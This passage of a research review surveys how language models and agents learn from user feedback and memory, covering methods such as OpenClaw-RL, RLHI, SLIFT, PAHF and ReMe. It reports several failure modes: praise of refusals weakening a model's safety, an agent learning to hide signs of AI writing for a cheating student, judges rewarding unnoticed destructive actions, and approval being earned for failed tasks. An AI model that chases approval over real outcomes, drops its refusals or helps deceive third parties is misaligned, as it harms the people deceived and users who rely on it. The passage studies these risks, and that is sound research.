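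One of the other simulated users disliked filler praise, such as an answer that begins with "Good question." A model can therefore learn to flatter less from a user who complains about flattery, but it would also learn to flatter more from a user who asked for that. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish well-meant replies from hostile ones, and warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but did not test this.

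### When praise weakens refusals

Training a model on a user's approval of its good behaviour can make it less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, gave Qwen3 14B a set of 20 harmful requests, and it initially responded safely to all of them. A simulated user praised its refusals with comments such as "I appreciate the clear and firm response". The researchers used these comments to train the model repeatedly by self-distillation. On SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of unsafe requests, the model complied with 31% of requests before training and up to 55% afterwards. The figure reached 64% in a variant that trained the model on answers it had written after seeing the user's advice.

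The advantage formula helps explain how this is possible. It measures how the model's probabilities change when it reads the user's comment. That change may not match what the user meant, so praising a refusal won't necessarily make refusing more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the changes were concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, where other research suggests that safety training has most of its effect. They suspect that the comment shifts these tokens slightly and that each round of training amplifies the shift. Compliance did not rise when the added text was the explicit instruction "Do not help with my request".

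The researchers designed the experiment to find a failure. They trained the model repeatedly on a handful of harmful requests and reported the version that did worst on safety among those that still wrote sensible text. Harmless requests picked at random did not cause the problem, although specially selected ones did. A model that learns from thousands of varied conversations may therefore be much less vulnerable. But Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test their models on harmful requests, so the improved scores don't show whether the models became less safe.

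### A score and a hint

OpenClaw-RL (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, combines evaluative and directive signals in a single update. It builds on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can work with the files on a user's computer. The system trains the agent while people use it. Separate components serve the model, judge its actions and adjust its weights, so users don't have to wait for training.

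After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. The judge is told to count thanks or a move to the next task as positive, and a request to redo or change something as negative. If the reply shows how the action could have been better, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For the answer about water, the hint might be "Reply with the single word YES or NO." The model rescores its answer after reading this hint, whereas in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method it reads the user's raw reply.

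The training objective is the sum of two parts with equal weight, one from the score and one from the hint. In a simplified version that considers only the tokens the model actually wrote, each token's advantage is

A = score + log[ π(token | context, hint) / π(token | context) ],

with the logarithm limited, or clipped, to the range from −1 to +1. Take the earlier probabilities and a score of −1 for the answer about water. The comma's −1.39 becomes −1, for a total of −2. The word "YES" gets −1 + 0.18 = −0.82. The score therefore pushes against the correct word as well as the superfluous ones, and the hint directs more of the push at the superfluous ones. Scores are still worth having because most replies yield one, whereas fewer contain a usable correction.

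Clipping prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. If a hint cuts a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.0006, the logarithm of the ratio is −6.9, about five times that of the comma. The developers found such extreme values in practice. In an experiment with an agent that used tools to solve mathematical problems, training without clipping made the answers grow longer until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when clipping was used.

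The full version also adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. At each point it compares the four most likely tokens, so it can raise the probability of a better alternative as well as lower that of the token the model chose. When the developers limited it to the tokens the model wrote, the system needed about three times as many sessions to learn what users wanted.

The judge writes several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's lists of most likely tokens the least, added up over the whole answer. This is meant to keep training stable, because a vague or irrelevant hint can make the model give high probability to tokens it would almost never have written, and training towards those is erratic. In tests with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, this rule reduced the average number of sessions from 16.1 with a randomly chosen hint to 12.5.

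However, the selection rule measures how little a hint changes the model's probabilities, not whether the hint is correct. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which describes a related system, reports that about a third of the hints its model wrote for itself were incorrect or empty. An empty hint changes the probabilities very little, so the rule could prefer it to a useful one.

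### Three simulated users

The developers tested OpenClaw-RL on three simulated users who dealt with school mathematics homework. A student wanted solutions that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. No user mentioned these wishes in the first message of a session. The developers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first answer to meet the user's wishes three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users, who either shared one model or each trained their own. Mem0 is a memory system, so it does not change the model's weights.

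| Method | Users trained together | Users trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than saving notes when the users shared a model, but not when each user had a separate one. An agent with notes took about as long in both conditions. The developers think sharing helped because the three users' goals are related. It also helped because the shared model had learned from about thirty sessions by the time each user had held about ten.

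One model could easily serve all three users because they brought different tasks. A model can learn to write plainly when solving a problem and warmly when commenting on one. If two students had wanted opposite styles for the same homework, the model could not have picked the right style from the request alone.

The tests for success were also crude. A grading comment counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a teacher's comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases like "well done!" After training, the feedback on one correct solution grew from "Correct answer: 189 hours." to several paragraphs of compliments, including "Brilliant work!" The longer feedback satisfied the teacher, but the student might have learned more from a comment that didn't overpraise routine arithmetic.

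### The student's wish

According to The Decoder, the simulated student does not want to be flagged as an AI user. The developers treated an answer as AI-written in style if it contained signs such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final result. When the users shared a model, the agent learned to leave these out in 11.6 sessions, about as quickly as it learned to please the teacher (11.4). With separate models, it took longer to learn the student's preference (19.2 sessions) than the teacher's (14.0).

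Nothing in the system checks whether a preference should be served. The judge is instructed to decide whether the agent fulfilled the user's intent, and this applies equally to a student who wants to pass off a machine's work as his own. The developers' published instructions for the simulated student are milder than their description of him. They tell him to ask for clear explanations and forbid him to ask the agent to hide its help. But whatever the student's motive, the agent passed the test by removing the signs of AI writing.

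In RLHF, the person who judges an answer is usually not the person who benefits from it, so a developer can tell annotators to give low ratings to answers that help with cheating. In OpenClaw-RL, a student who asks for help with cheating also judges the answer, and the teacher he deceives gives no feedback. OpenClaw-RL's developers do warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison the model, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data.

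Tool outputs can also mislead the judge. It is instructed to treat a tool result without an error as a sign that the action worked and to give the action a positive score. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the computer normally reports no error, so the judge would score the deletion +1 unless it noticed the mistake in some other way.

### Rewrites and user histories

Meta's method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), applies some checks before a user's reply can change the model's weights. Jin and colleagues tried two versions, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

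In the version with user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer based on the user's reply. DPO then trains the model on the two answers, with the revision as the preferred response. The model is instructed to keep the revision within safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". This could stop a user from teaching the model to explain how to make a weapon. It would probably not stop the student from teaching it to drop bold text and numbered lists, because that request looks harmless.

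The version with user-based rewards learns from requests that received no feedback. A language model summarises the user's past messages into a persona, a list of up to five points about how she likes to be answered. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the persona scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair for DPO.

Both versions also show the model the persona during training, so that it learns which style each kind of user wants. This matters because users' preferences differ. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow.

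Jin and colleagues tested the resulting models on later messages from real users. They measured how often OpenAI's o3 model, used as the judge, rated each model's answer above ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% |
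| User-based rewards | 51.3% |

Users' information helped, but most of the improvement came without it. User-guided rewrites gained about 20 points, while rewrites made without the feedback gained about 14. On AlpacaEval, which has no individual users, users' information made almost no difference. User-based rewards raised the score from 20.9% to 77.9%, and the same training without personas raised it to 77.0%. In a small human study, ten people compared the trained models with the original Llama. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. The study did not include the versions trained without users' information.

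Filtering made a much larger difference. On the test with real users' messages, user-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. The filter discards rewrites that the reward model scores below the original answer, as well as pairs that seem to come from poor prompts. RLHI therefore still depends on a reward model, which self-distillation was meant to avoid. The reward model does provide a check on bad corrections that doesn't come from the user who made them. But the filter is only as good as the reward model, which may favor agreeable answers, as users do.

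Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

### How widely a correction applies

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, use the original request to work out how widely a correction should apply. Their system, SLIFT, has a language model split each reply into separate points and sort them into three groups:

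- A fix is something that every valid answer to the request needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had already set.
- A specification is a refinement that fits the request but wasn't required by it, such as an analogy with cooking.
- Everything else, such as a new request or an ambiguous remark, has no effect on training.

"I said YES or NO only" is a fix, because the user had already asked for a one-word answer. A request to make an email more formal is a specification if the user had not mentioned tone before.

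SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights. One set learns the fixes by self-distillation and changes how the model answers by default. The other learns from the specifications. It takes the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement for the model to incorporate. A user's taste for cooking analogies should then affect only the answers where such an analogy is likely to be welcome. Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks for learning from feedback.

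SLIFT sorts each point by how it relates to the task, not by why the user wants it. A solution without bold text or numbered lists is still valid, so SLIFT would treat the student's wish as a specification and learn when to apply it.

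## Do users' corrections help? Two studies that disagree

A capable model can often improve a poor answer just by trying again, so training it on users' corrections is worthwhile only if they make the second attempt better than it would have been without them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on corrections helped with short questions but hurt performance on longer, harder ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections are very useful and that the usual tests fail to detect this.

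### What users object to

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users had come to compare chatbots, while WildChat users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers read 109 conversations and marked each user message after the first as praise, an objection or neither. Users could object by rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct it, or asking for something missing.

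Feedback was very common, and nearly all of it was negative. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Jin and colleagues reported a rate of only 26.5% for WildChat, so the rate depends heavily on which conversations researchers sample and how they define feedback.

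Most objections seem to have been about poor answers rather than refusals, which made up less than 3% of the chatbots' replies and were no more common before an objection than elsewhere. Praise was harder to trust, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. So Liu and colleagues concentrated on objections.

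The researchers needed thousands of user messages containing feedback, so they used GPT-4o-mini to find them. When they checked its results against their own labels for whole conversations, it had found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the noise in the training data therefore came from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes rather than from users.

### Training on objections

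GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers to each request that had drawn an objection, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the objection. Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, so either set could improve the small models. The difference between the results from the two sets should show how much the objections helped.

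The table compares the two kinds of training. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has real users' requests that are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers to both.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with objections | WildBench, without → with objections |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
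| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Objections improved the MT-Bench score in three cases out of four and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Vicuna did no better when the researchers trained it with KTO, using only the direction of the feedback (praise or objection). Its MT-Bench score barely moved, and its WildBench score fell to 21.3 or 24.3.

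Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unstated may follow such requests less closely.

The comparison also has a flaw that could explain part of the result. GPT-4o-mini saw either both the old answer and the objection or neither. A weak old answer may therefore have made the new one worse, even if the objection was useful.

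### The reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this by showing the model the old answer in both conditions. They asked a model, without training it, to revise an answer with or without the user's feedback, and checked whether the revision resolved the problem.

They made their first dataset by deliberately damaging good answers. They took 500 difficult requests, mainly about programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then made four damaged versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users lost its condition, so it would delete every user. The same model also wrote a short complaint that a user might type in response to each damaged answer. Since the researchers knew what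 was wrong with each answer, they could be fairly sure that the complaint was right. People checked 64 of the damaged answers and confirmed the error in 92%.

The second dataset had 1,000 real objections from ShareLM, an open collection of conversations. For both datasets, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the revision addressed the feedback.

| Answers | Model revising them | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
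|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged on purpose | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Damaged on purpose | Qwen3-8B (small) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the small model on damaged answers, 49.2% and 80.8%, which would make the gain about 32 points instead of 35. With either pair, feedback helped both models, and it helped the small one more.

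The content of the complaint mattered too. The small model resolved 49% of the problems with no feedback, about 60% when the user said only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the user said what was wrong, and 81% when the user explained how to fix it. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which gives the model about as much information as a thumbs-down, therefore produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did.

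### Why a judge might miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of the two revisions, this time without showing it the feedback. On real conversations, it chose the revision written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model's revisions and 52% to 35% for the small one's. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the revision written with feedback had resolved the problem and the other had not. Gemini still chose the revision written with feedback in only 34% of the large model's 215 pairs and 54% of the small model's 274.

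They argue that models struggle to judge fixes they could not have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the small model's revisions of damaged answers. It picked the repaired one 88% of the time when it had been able to repair the same answer without help, and 72% when it had needed feedback. They also found that feedback led to more changes in substance and fewer in style, and they think judges give too much credit for style. If they are right, the graders in Liu and colleagues' study may have missed real improvements.

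However, when the judge compared an original answer with its damaged copy, it chose the original 97 to 99% of the time. The two texts were almost identical, so the error was easy to spot. Separate revisions differ in many other ways, and those differences may have caused the judge to miss the error as much as an inability to recognise it did.

A simpler explanation for the results on real conversations is that the judge did not know what the user had asked to change. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a judge that reads only the first message has no reason to prefer the vegan version. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much a judge's information matters by asking three models of very different prices to find unsupported claims, with and without the source text. Guessing would score 50% on their measure of accuracy.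 The best judge without the source scored 59%, and the worst judge with it scored 78%.

Liu and colleagues had already tried showing the user's objection to the reward model that compared their new answers. The reward model scored the informed answer higher than the fresh one in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases without the objection, and in 48% and 44% with it. The missing objection therefore explains most of the informed answers' deficit, but including it still gave them no advantage over the fresh answers.

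Showing an LLM judge the correction may not be enough to make it grade accurately. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which LLM judges had to grade answers against a supplied reference answer. The judges often ignored the reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. A correction is most valuable when it fixes an error the model has learned, and a judge that has learned the same error may mark the corrected answer down.

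### Following feedback and fixing the answer

"Resolved" means the revision did what the feedback asked. For the damaged answers, this is nearly the same as fixing the error, because the researchers created the error and the complaint together. In real conversations, the feedback itself may be wrong. If a user insists on an incorrect date, by mistake or dishonestly, and the model adopts it, the judge can count the problem as resolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call their measure only an approximation on real data.

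Kumar and colleagues show that following bad feedback can make a model's work worse. They had a model revise texts that were supposed to meet certain constraints. The first drafts met them 84% of the time. The rate fell to 70% after the model followed complaints from a judge that had not seen the task. It rose to 87% when they only told the model to revise, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of the failures. The judge was also a model, but a user who misunderstands a problem could mislead a model in much the same way.

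The judge's verdicts on real revisions were also unreliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared them with a human annotator's using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real ones, where the comparison covered 63 examples. Suppose the judge and the annotator each gave the label "resolved" 60% of the time, which is close to the average of the four rates for real conversations. They would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). A kappa of 0.24 would then mean about 64% agreement, and 0.81 would mean about 91%.

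Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is. Li, Gao and Yu (2023) warn in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* that kappa can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If both raters had said "resolved" 95% of the time, a kappa of 0.24 would mean 93% agreement. Such a skew is unlikely here, since the judge's rates ranged from 26% to 89%.

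Such errors weaken the finding that judges overlook corrections. Suppose both of the large model's revisions were good in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the judge wrongly failed one good revision in ten. It would then pass the informed revision and fail the other in 63 cases (700 × 0.9 × 0.1). These would make up nearly 30% of the 215 pairs that were counted as ones the informed revision should have won, even though either choice would have been acceptable. The evidence from damaged answers is stronger because the judge agreed well with the annotator on them, yet it chose the large model's repaired revision in only 55% of 205 pairs.

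### Personal and general feedback

The vegan recipe suits the user who asked for it, but not everyone who wants a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore had a model decide whether each real objection would improve the answer for another person with the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer checked 165 of its decisions and judged 86% correct. Their results for real conversations come only from the objections the model kept. Liu and colleagues trained on objections of every kind, so both studies could be right about the feedback they used.

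Li and colleagues set a stricter test for general feedback in SLIFT. Of the points they found in real users' replies, 19.4% were fixes that every valid answer needed, 42.9% were optional refinements, and 37.7% offered nothing reliable to learn. Only 50.4% of tasks with real users received feedback that was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97.0% of tasks with simulated users. Experiments with simulated complaints, including the one with damaged answers, may therefore make feedback look more useful than it is in practice.

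Their training results are some of the best evidence that real feedback can improve a model, because a program, not an LLM judge, scores one of the tests, IFEval. Training on real conversations raised Ministral3-14B's IFEval score from about 65.9% to 69.7%.

They also tested a model that learned refinements as part of its default behaviour. It scored 67.6% on IFEval, about the same as a model that learned only the fixes (67.3%). Mixing in personal wishes therefore did no visible harm on this test, so they are less likely to have caused the large losses on WildBench. But Li and colleagues did not train a model on revisions made without feedback, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from what users wrote.

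### When users can see the result

An earlier experiment avoided many of these problems because both the user and an outside observer could see whether the agent had succeeded. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) used a game in which two players collect matching cards in a 3D world. A person typed instructions, such as which card to pick up, and an agent carried them out. The person watched and could press a button at any moment to approve or disapprove.

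The system counted approval as +1 and disapproval as −1. It matched each press to the action the agent had started just before it, allowing 0.2 seconds for the person to react. An action without feedback usually received the reward of the next action that had feedback, if there was one within eight steps. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

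They retrained the agent after each of several rounds of play, using the same kind of policy gradient as Cursor. The share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the eleventh. Paid workers judged its success by watching replays, so the result did not depend on the button presses used to train the agent.

Part of this gain came from people learning to give better instructions. To separate that from the effect of training, Suhr and Artzi had people play with either the first agent or the last without telling them which. The first agent now got 70.4% right and the last 83.6%, so training accounted for about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, disapproval also helped. An agent that learned only from approval reached 76.8% by the fourth round, while one that learned from both approval and disapproval reached 81.0%.

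The players were more like hired annotators than ordinary users. They were paid, had passed a quiz, and knew that their feedback would train the agent. They also pressed buttons instead of writing corrections. The experiment shows that live feedback can improve an agent when people can see what it does and want it to succeed, but it provides little evidence about whether written corrections help.

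*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows that users' approval can be misleading when they cannot see the result. Small agents worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model classified as approved by the users. In an online shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right, four out of five agents did nearly as well after two weeks as agents trained on the true outcomes. In a customer-service test, the customer saw the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done the job. The separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

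### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would use real people and tasks whose results a program can check, such as repairing software that must pass a hidden set of tests. Whenever a user objected, a model would make three separate revisions of its old work: one with the objection, one without it, and one with an objection from an unrelated conversation. Researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of revisions, then give all the copies new tasks from other users.

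If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the copy trained with the users' own objections should pass more hidden tests than the others, even if an LLM judge rates them all the same. If it passes no more than the copy trained without objections, the doubts about corrections as training data would no longer depend on an LLM judge's ratings. The copy trained with unrelated objections would show whether a model benefits from what the user wrote or only from being told to try harder. A fourth copy, trained only on revisions that passed the tests, would show how much harm the users' mistakes had done.

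Personal corrections need a different test, because another user's task cannot show whether they helped. The researchers could train a model on one person's corrections. That person would then compare its answers to her later requests with those of a model without that training, not knowing which model wrote which answer.

The experiment would have to be large. If the copies solve about 70% of tasks and the true difference between two of them is three percentage points, each copy would have to attempt roughly 3,500 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LLM judges could reduce the number of results that need checking, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

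A study of whether corrections help should also run for more than one round of training. The four agents in Kongsilp's shop that had learned well from their users scored 53 to 60 points out of 100 after two weeks, but only 9 to 22 after 60 days, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures.

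## Agents that rewrite their own memory and instructions

An agent can learn from a correction without any training if it writes the correction down and reads it again before the next similar task. Take again the company that rejects expense forms without a scanned receipt. When the agent forgets the scan, the user writes, "You have to scan the receipt first." A typical system handles her message in four steps:

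1. It records the message, along with her original request and what the agent did.
2. A language model distils the record into a short rule, such as "Scan the receipt before filling in the expense form."
3. The system stores the rule with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about.
4. When she makes a new request, the system computes its embedding, retrieves the stored rules with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the model's prompt.

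The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A mistake at any step can keep the agent from applying the lesson correctly. The model may turn the message into a rule that is too broad, such as "Scan every document before filling in any form". Retrieval may also miss a good rule. If she next asks the agent to "claim back my train fare", the embedding of that request may not be close enough to that of the rule about expense forms.

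Some widely used products already save text in this way. ChatGPT can carry notes about a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can write notes about a project, including corrections it has received, in files the user can read and edit. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a recent move towards storing procedures as skills, which people can read, keep in numbered versions and share between agents. One research system, Memento-Skills, writes new skills as it works and learns which skill to load, according to *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026).

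### Questions before, corrections after

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), a Meta system designed for users whose tastes are unknown to the agent at first and may change. PAHF adds a question to the usual loop. The agent first searches its notes about the user. If her request is ambiguous and the notes don't clarify it, the agent asks her one question, saves the answer and then acts.

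If the user corrects the result, a language model checks whether the message contains personal information, to filter out remarks like "Thank you". The model then condenses the message into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model rewrites that note to include the new information. Otherwise, the system adds the new note separately.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in two settings. In one, the agent controlled a text-only robot, reading a description of a home or office and choosing what to fetch or where to put something for each of 40 users. The users' preferences were deliberately odd and depended on circumstances, so that the agent could not infer them from common sense. One user usually liked black coffee but preferred herbal tea when drowsy. In the other, the agent shopped for 20 users, choosing one of three products or none. A product was acceptable only if every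 listed feature suited the user, and the wrong products often had only one unsuitable feature.

A language model played the users, though in the shopping setting a simple program checked each purchase and named the feature that was wrong. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, first practised with feedback and then took a test without any. The researchers changed the users' preferences, let the agent practise again and gave it a second test. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

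| Agent | Robot, first test | Robot, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections account for most of PAHF's success. Letting the agent ask questions as well raised test scores by at most 3.4 points, and by only half a point in the robot setting after the change. Questions helped more at the start of practice, when agents had no notes, and those that could ask made far fewer mistakes on their first attempts. Avoiding those mistakes matters more when the agent is buying a washing machine than when it is fetching a drink.

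When preferences changed, the robot agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Once it had a note about somebody's favourite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept fetching the old favourite. In the shopping setting, all three agents with a memory scored far higher after the change than before. The test after the change may have been easier for them for some other reason, so the robot setting shows more clearly how they handle change.

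A proof in the paper shows why an agent needs corrections. Suppose a user switches from one option to another at a random point during T tasks, and nothing in her requests reveals the switch. An agent that never learns from corrections will make at least about T/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 tasks. An agent that updates its note after its first mistake will make one. Questions reduce mistakes on requests that the notes don't settle. If each question has m possible answers and narrows down the possibilities evenly, k questions cut the chance of a mistake to at most

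m^(−k).

With 200 ambiguous requests and four possible answers to each question, asking one question per request leaves at most 50 mistakes on average, and asking two leaves at most 12.5.

These proofs assume that users answer truthfully and that a correction always reveals the right action. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF cannot handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Its filter checks whether a message contains personal information but not whether it is correct, so a confused user's error can be saved to the notes just as a valid correction would be.

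### Procedures from finished tasks

PAHF's notes mostly record what a user likes, while Memp and ReMe, two research systems from 2025, store procedures. Both systems learn mainly from whether the agent completed a task, so they need a way to check the result.

Fang and colleagues built Memp's first memories from correct solutions to training tasks. They compared three ways of storing a solution: the full record of every step, a short script that a model wrote from the record, and both together. In ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, GPT-4o completed 42% of the test tasks without memory, 56% with scripts, 74% with full records and 78% with both. It also needed about 15 steps per task with both, compared with 24 without memory.

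The results for travel planning were mixed. With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's score for common sense rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its score for meeting hard constraints, such as the traveller's budget, fell from 12.9 to 9.8. The paper says that every form of memory beat having none on both benchmarks, but the hard-constraint score is an exception. Plans that worked for earlier travellers may not have fit later travellers' budgets.

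Memp can also update its memory as it works. Fang and colleagues compared adding every new record, adding only the successful ones, and revising a stored procedure whenever the agent followed it and failed. Revision worked best. Retrieving more memories for each task improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, because the extra memories were less relevant and took up space in the prompt.

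*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ReMe, a system that stores smaller pieces of advice. The agent attempts each training task eight times, and a model compares the successes with the failures to draw lessons about what made the difference. Each lesson includes a description of when to use it. When a new task arrives, the system searches these descriptions and retrieves five lessons, which a model rewrites as guidance for that task.

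During later use, ReMe adds lessons only from successful attempts. If the agent fails, a model suggests what to change and the agent tries again, up to three times. The system keeps the suggestion only if a new attempt succeeds. It also counts how many times it has retrieved each lesson, f, and how many of those tasks succeeded, u. It deletes a lesson when

f ≥ 5 and u/f ≤ 0.5.

A lesson that the system has retrieved eight times, with three successes, has a ratio of 0.375, so ReMe deletes it.

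The researchers added these rules one at a time and tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on BFCL-V3, a benchmark for using software tools.

| What the memory keeps | Average success rate | At least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Lessons from every attempt | 40.8% | 62.0% |
| Lessons from successes only | 44.3% | 64.7% |
| Also lessons that a successful retry confirmed | 45.0% | 64.7% |
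| The same, with deletion | 45.2% | 68.0% |

Agents that saved everything did barely better than agents that saved nothing. Most of the improvement in average performance came from leaving out lessons from failed attempts, since a single failure often doesn't show what went wrong. Deleting items from memory hardly changed the average, but it made at least one success in four attempts more likely.

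Memory can also make an agent perform worse. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.0% of the time without memory and 24.7% with ReMe, but only 11.5% with LangMem, a memory module from the software company LangChain. Cao and colleagues say that ReMe lets the 8-billion-parameter model outperform a 14-billion-parameter one without memory. Averaged over both benchmarks, the smaller model was slightly more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts (55.0% to 54.7%), but the larger model had the higher average success rate.

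### Why unpruned memories decay

A memory that only grows tends to get worse because agents copy what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's solution tends to resemble the stored solution. If that solution was wrong, the agent repeats the error, and a system that saves everything then stores a second bad example.

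A hypothetical example shows how errors build up in an agent's memory. An agent has ten records of a certain kind of task, and one is wrong. For each new task, it picks a record at random and follows it. Following a wrong record always produces a wrong result, and following a right one produces a wrong result 5% of the time. If the agent saves every result as a new record, the expected share of wrong records rises from 10% to about 20% by the time it has 100 records, and to about 28% by 1,000. The share rises because new errors keep entering the memory and nothing removes the old ones.

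A good procedure can also go out of date. If the company stops asking for scanned receipts, the rule about scanning them wastes time on every expense form until somebody deletes it.

ReMe's deletion rule removes many bad lessons, but it measures how often tasks succeed, not how much a lesson helps. If a lesson raises the success rate on a very hard kind of task from 20% to 45%, the system will probably delete it, because 45% is below the threshold. It will probably keep a useless lesson about tasks that the agent gets right 90% of the time. To measure how much a lesson helps, the system would have to attempt some tasks without it and compare the results.

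### Refunds nobody asked for

Memp and ReMe learned from benchmarks that check whether the agent did the task, but a company's customer-service agent may have only customers' ratings to learn from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied what such an agent might learn from honest customers. The paper calls it "misevolution" when an agent's own learning leads it towards harmful behaviour that nobody intended.

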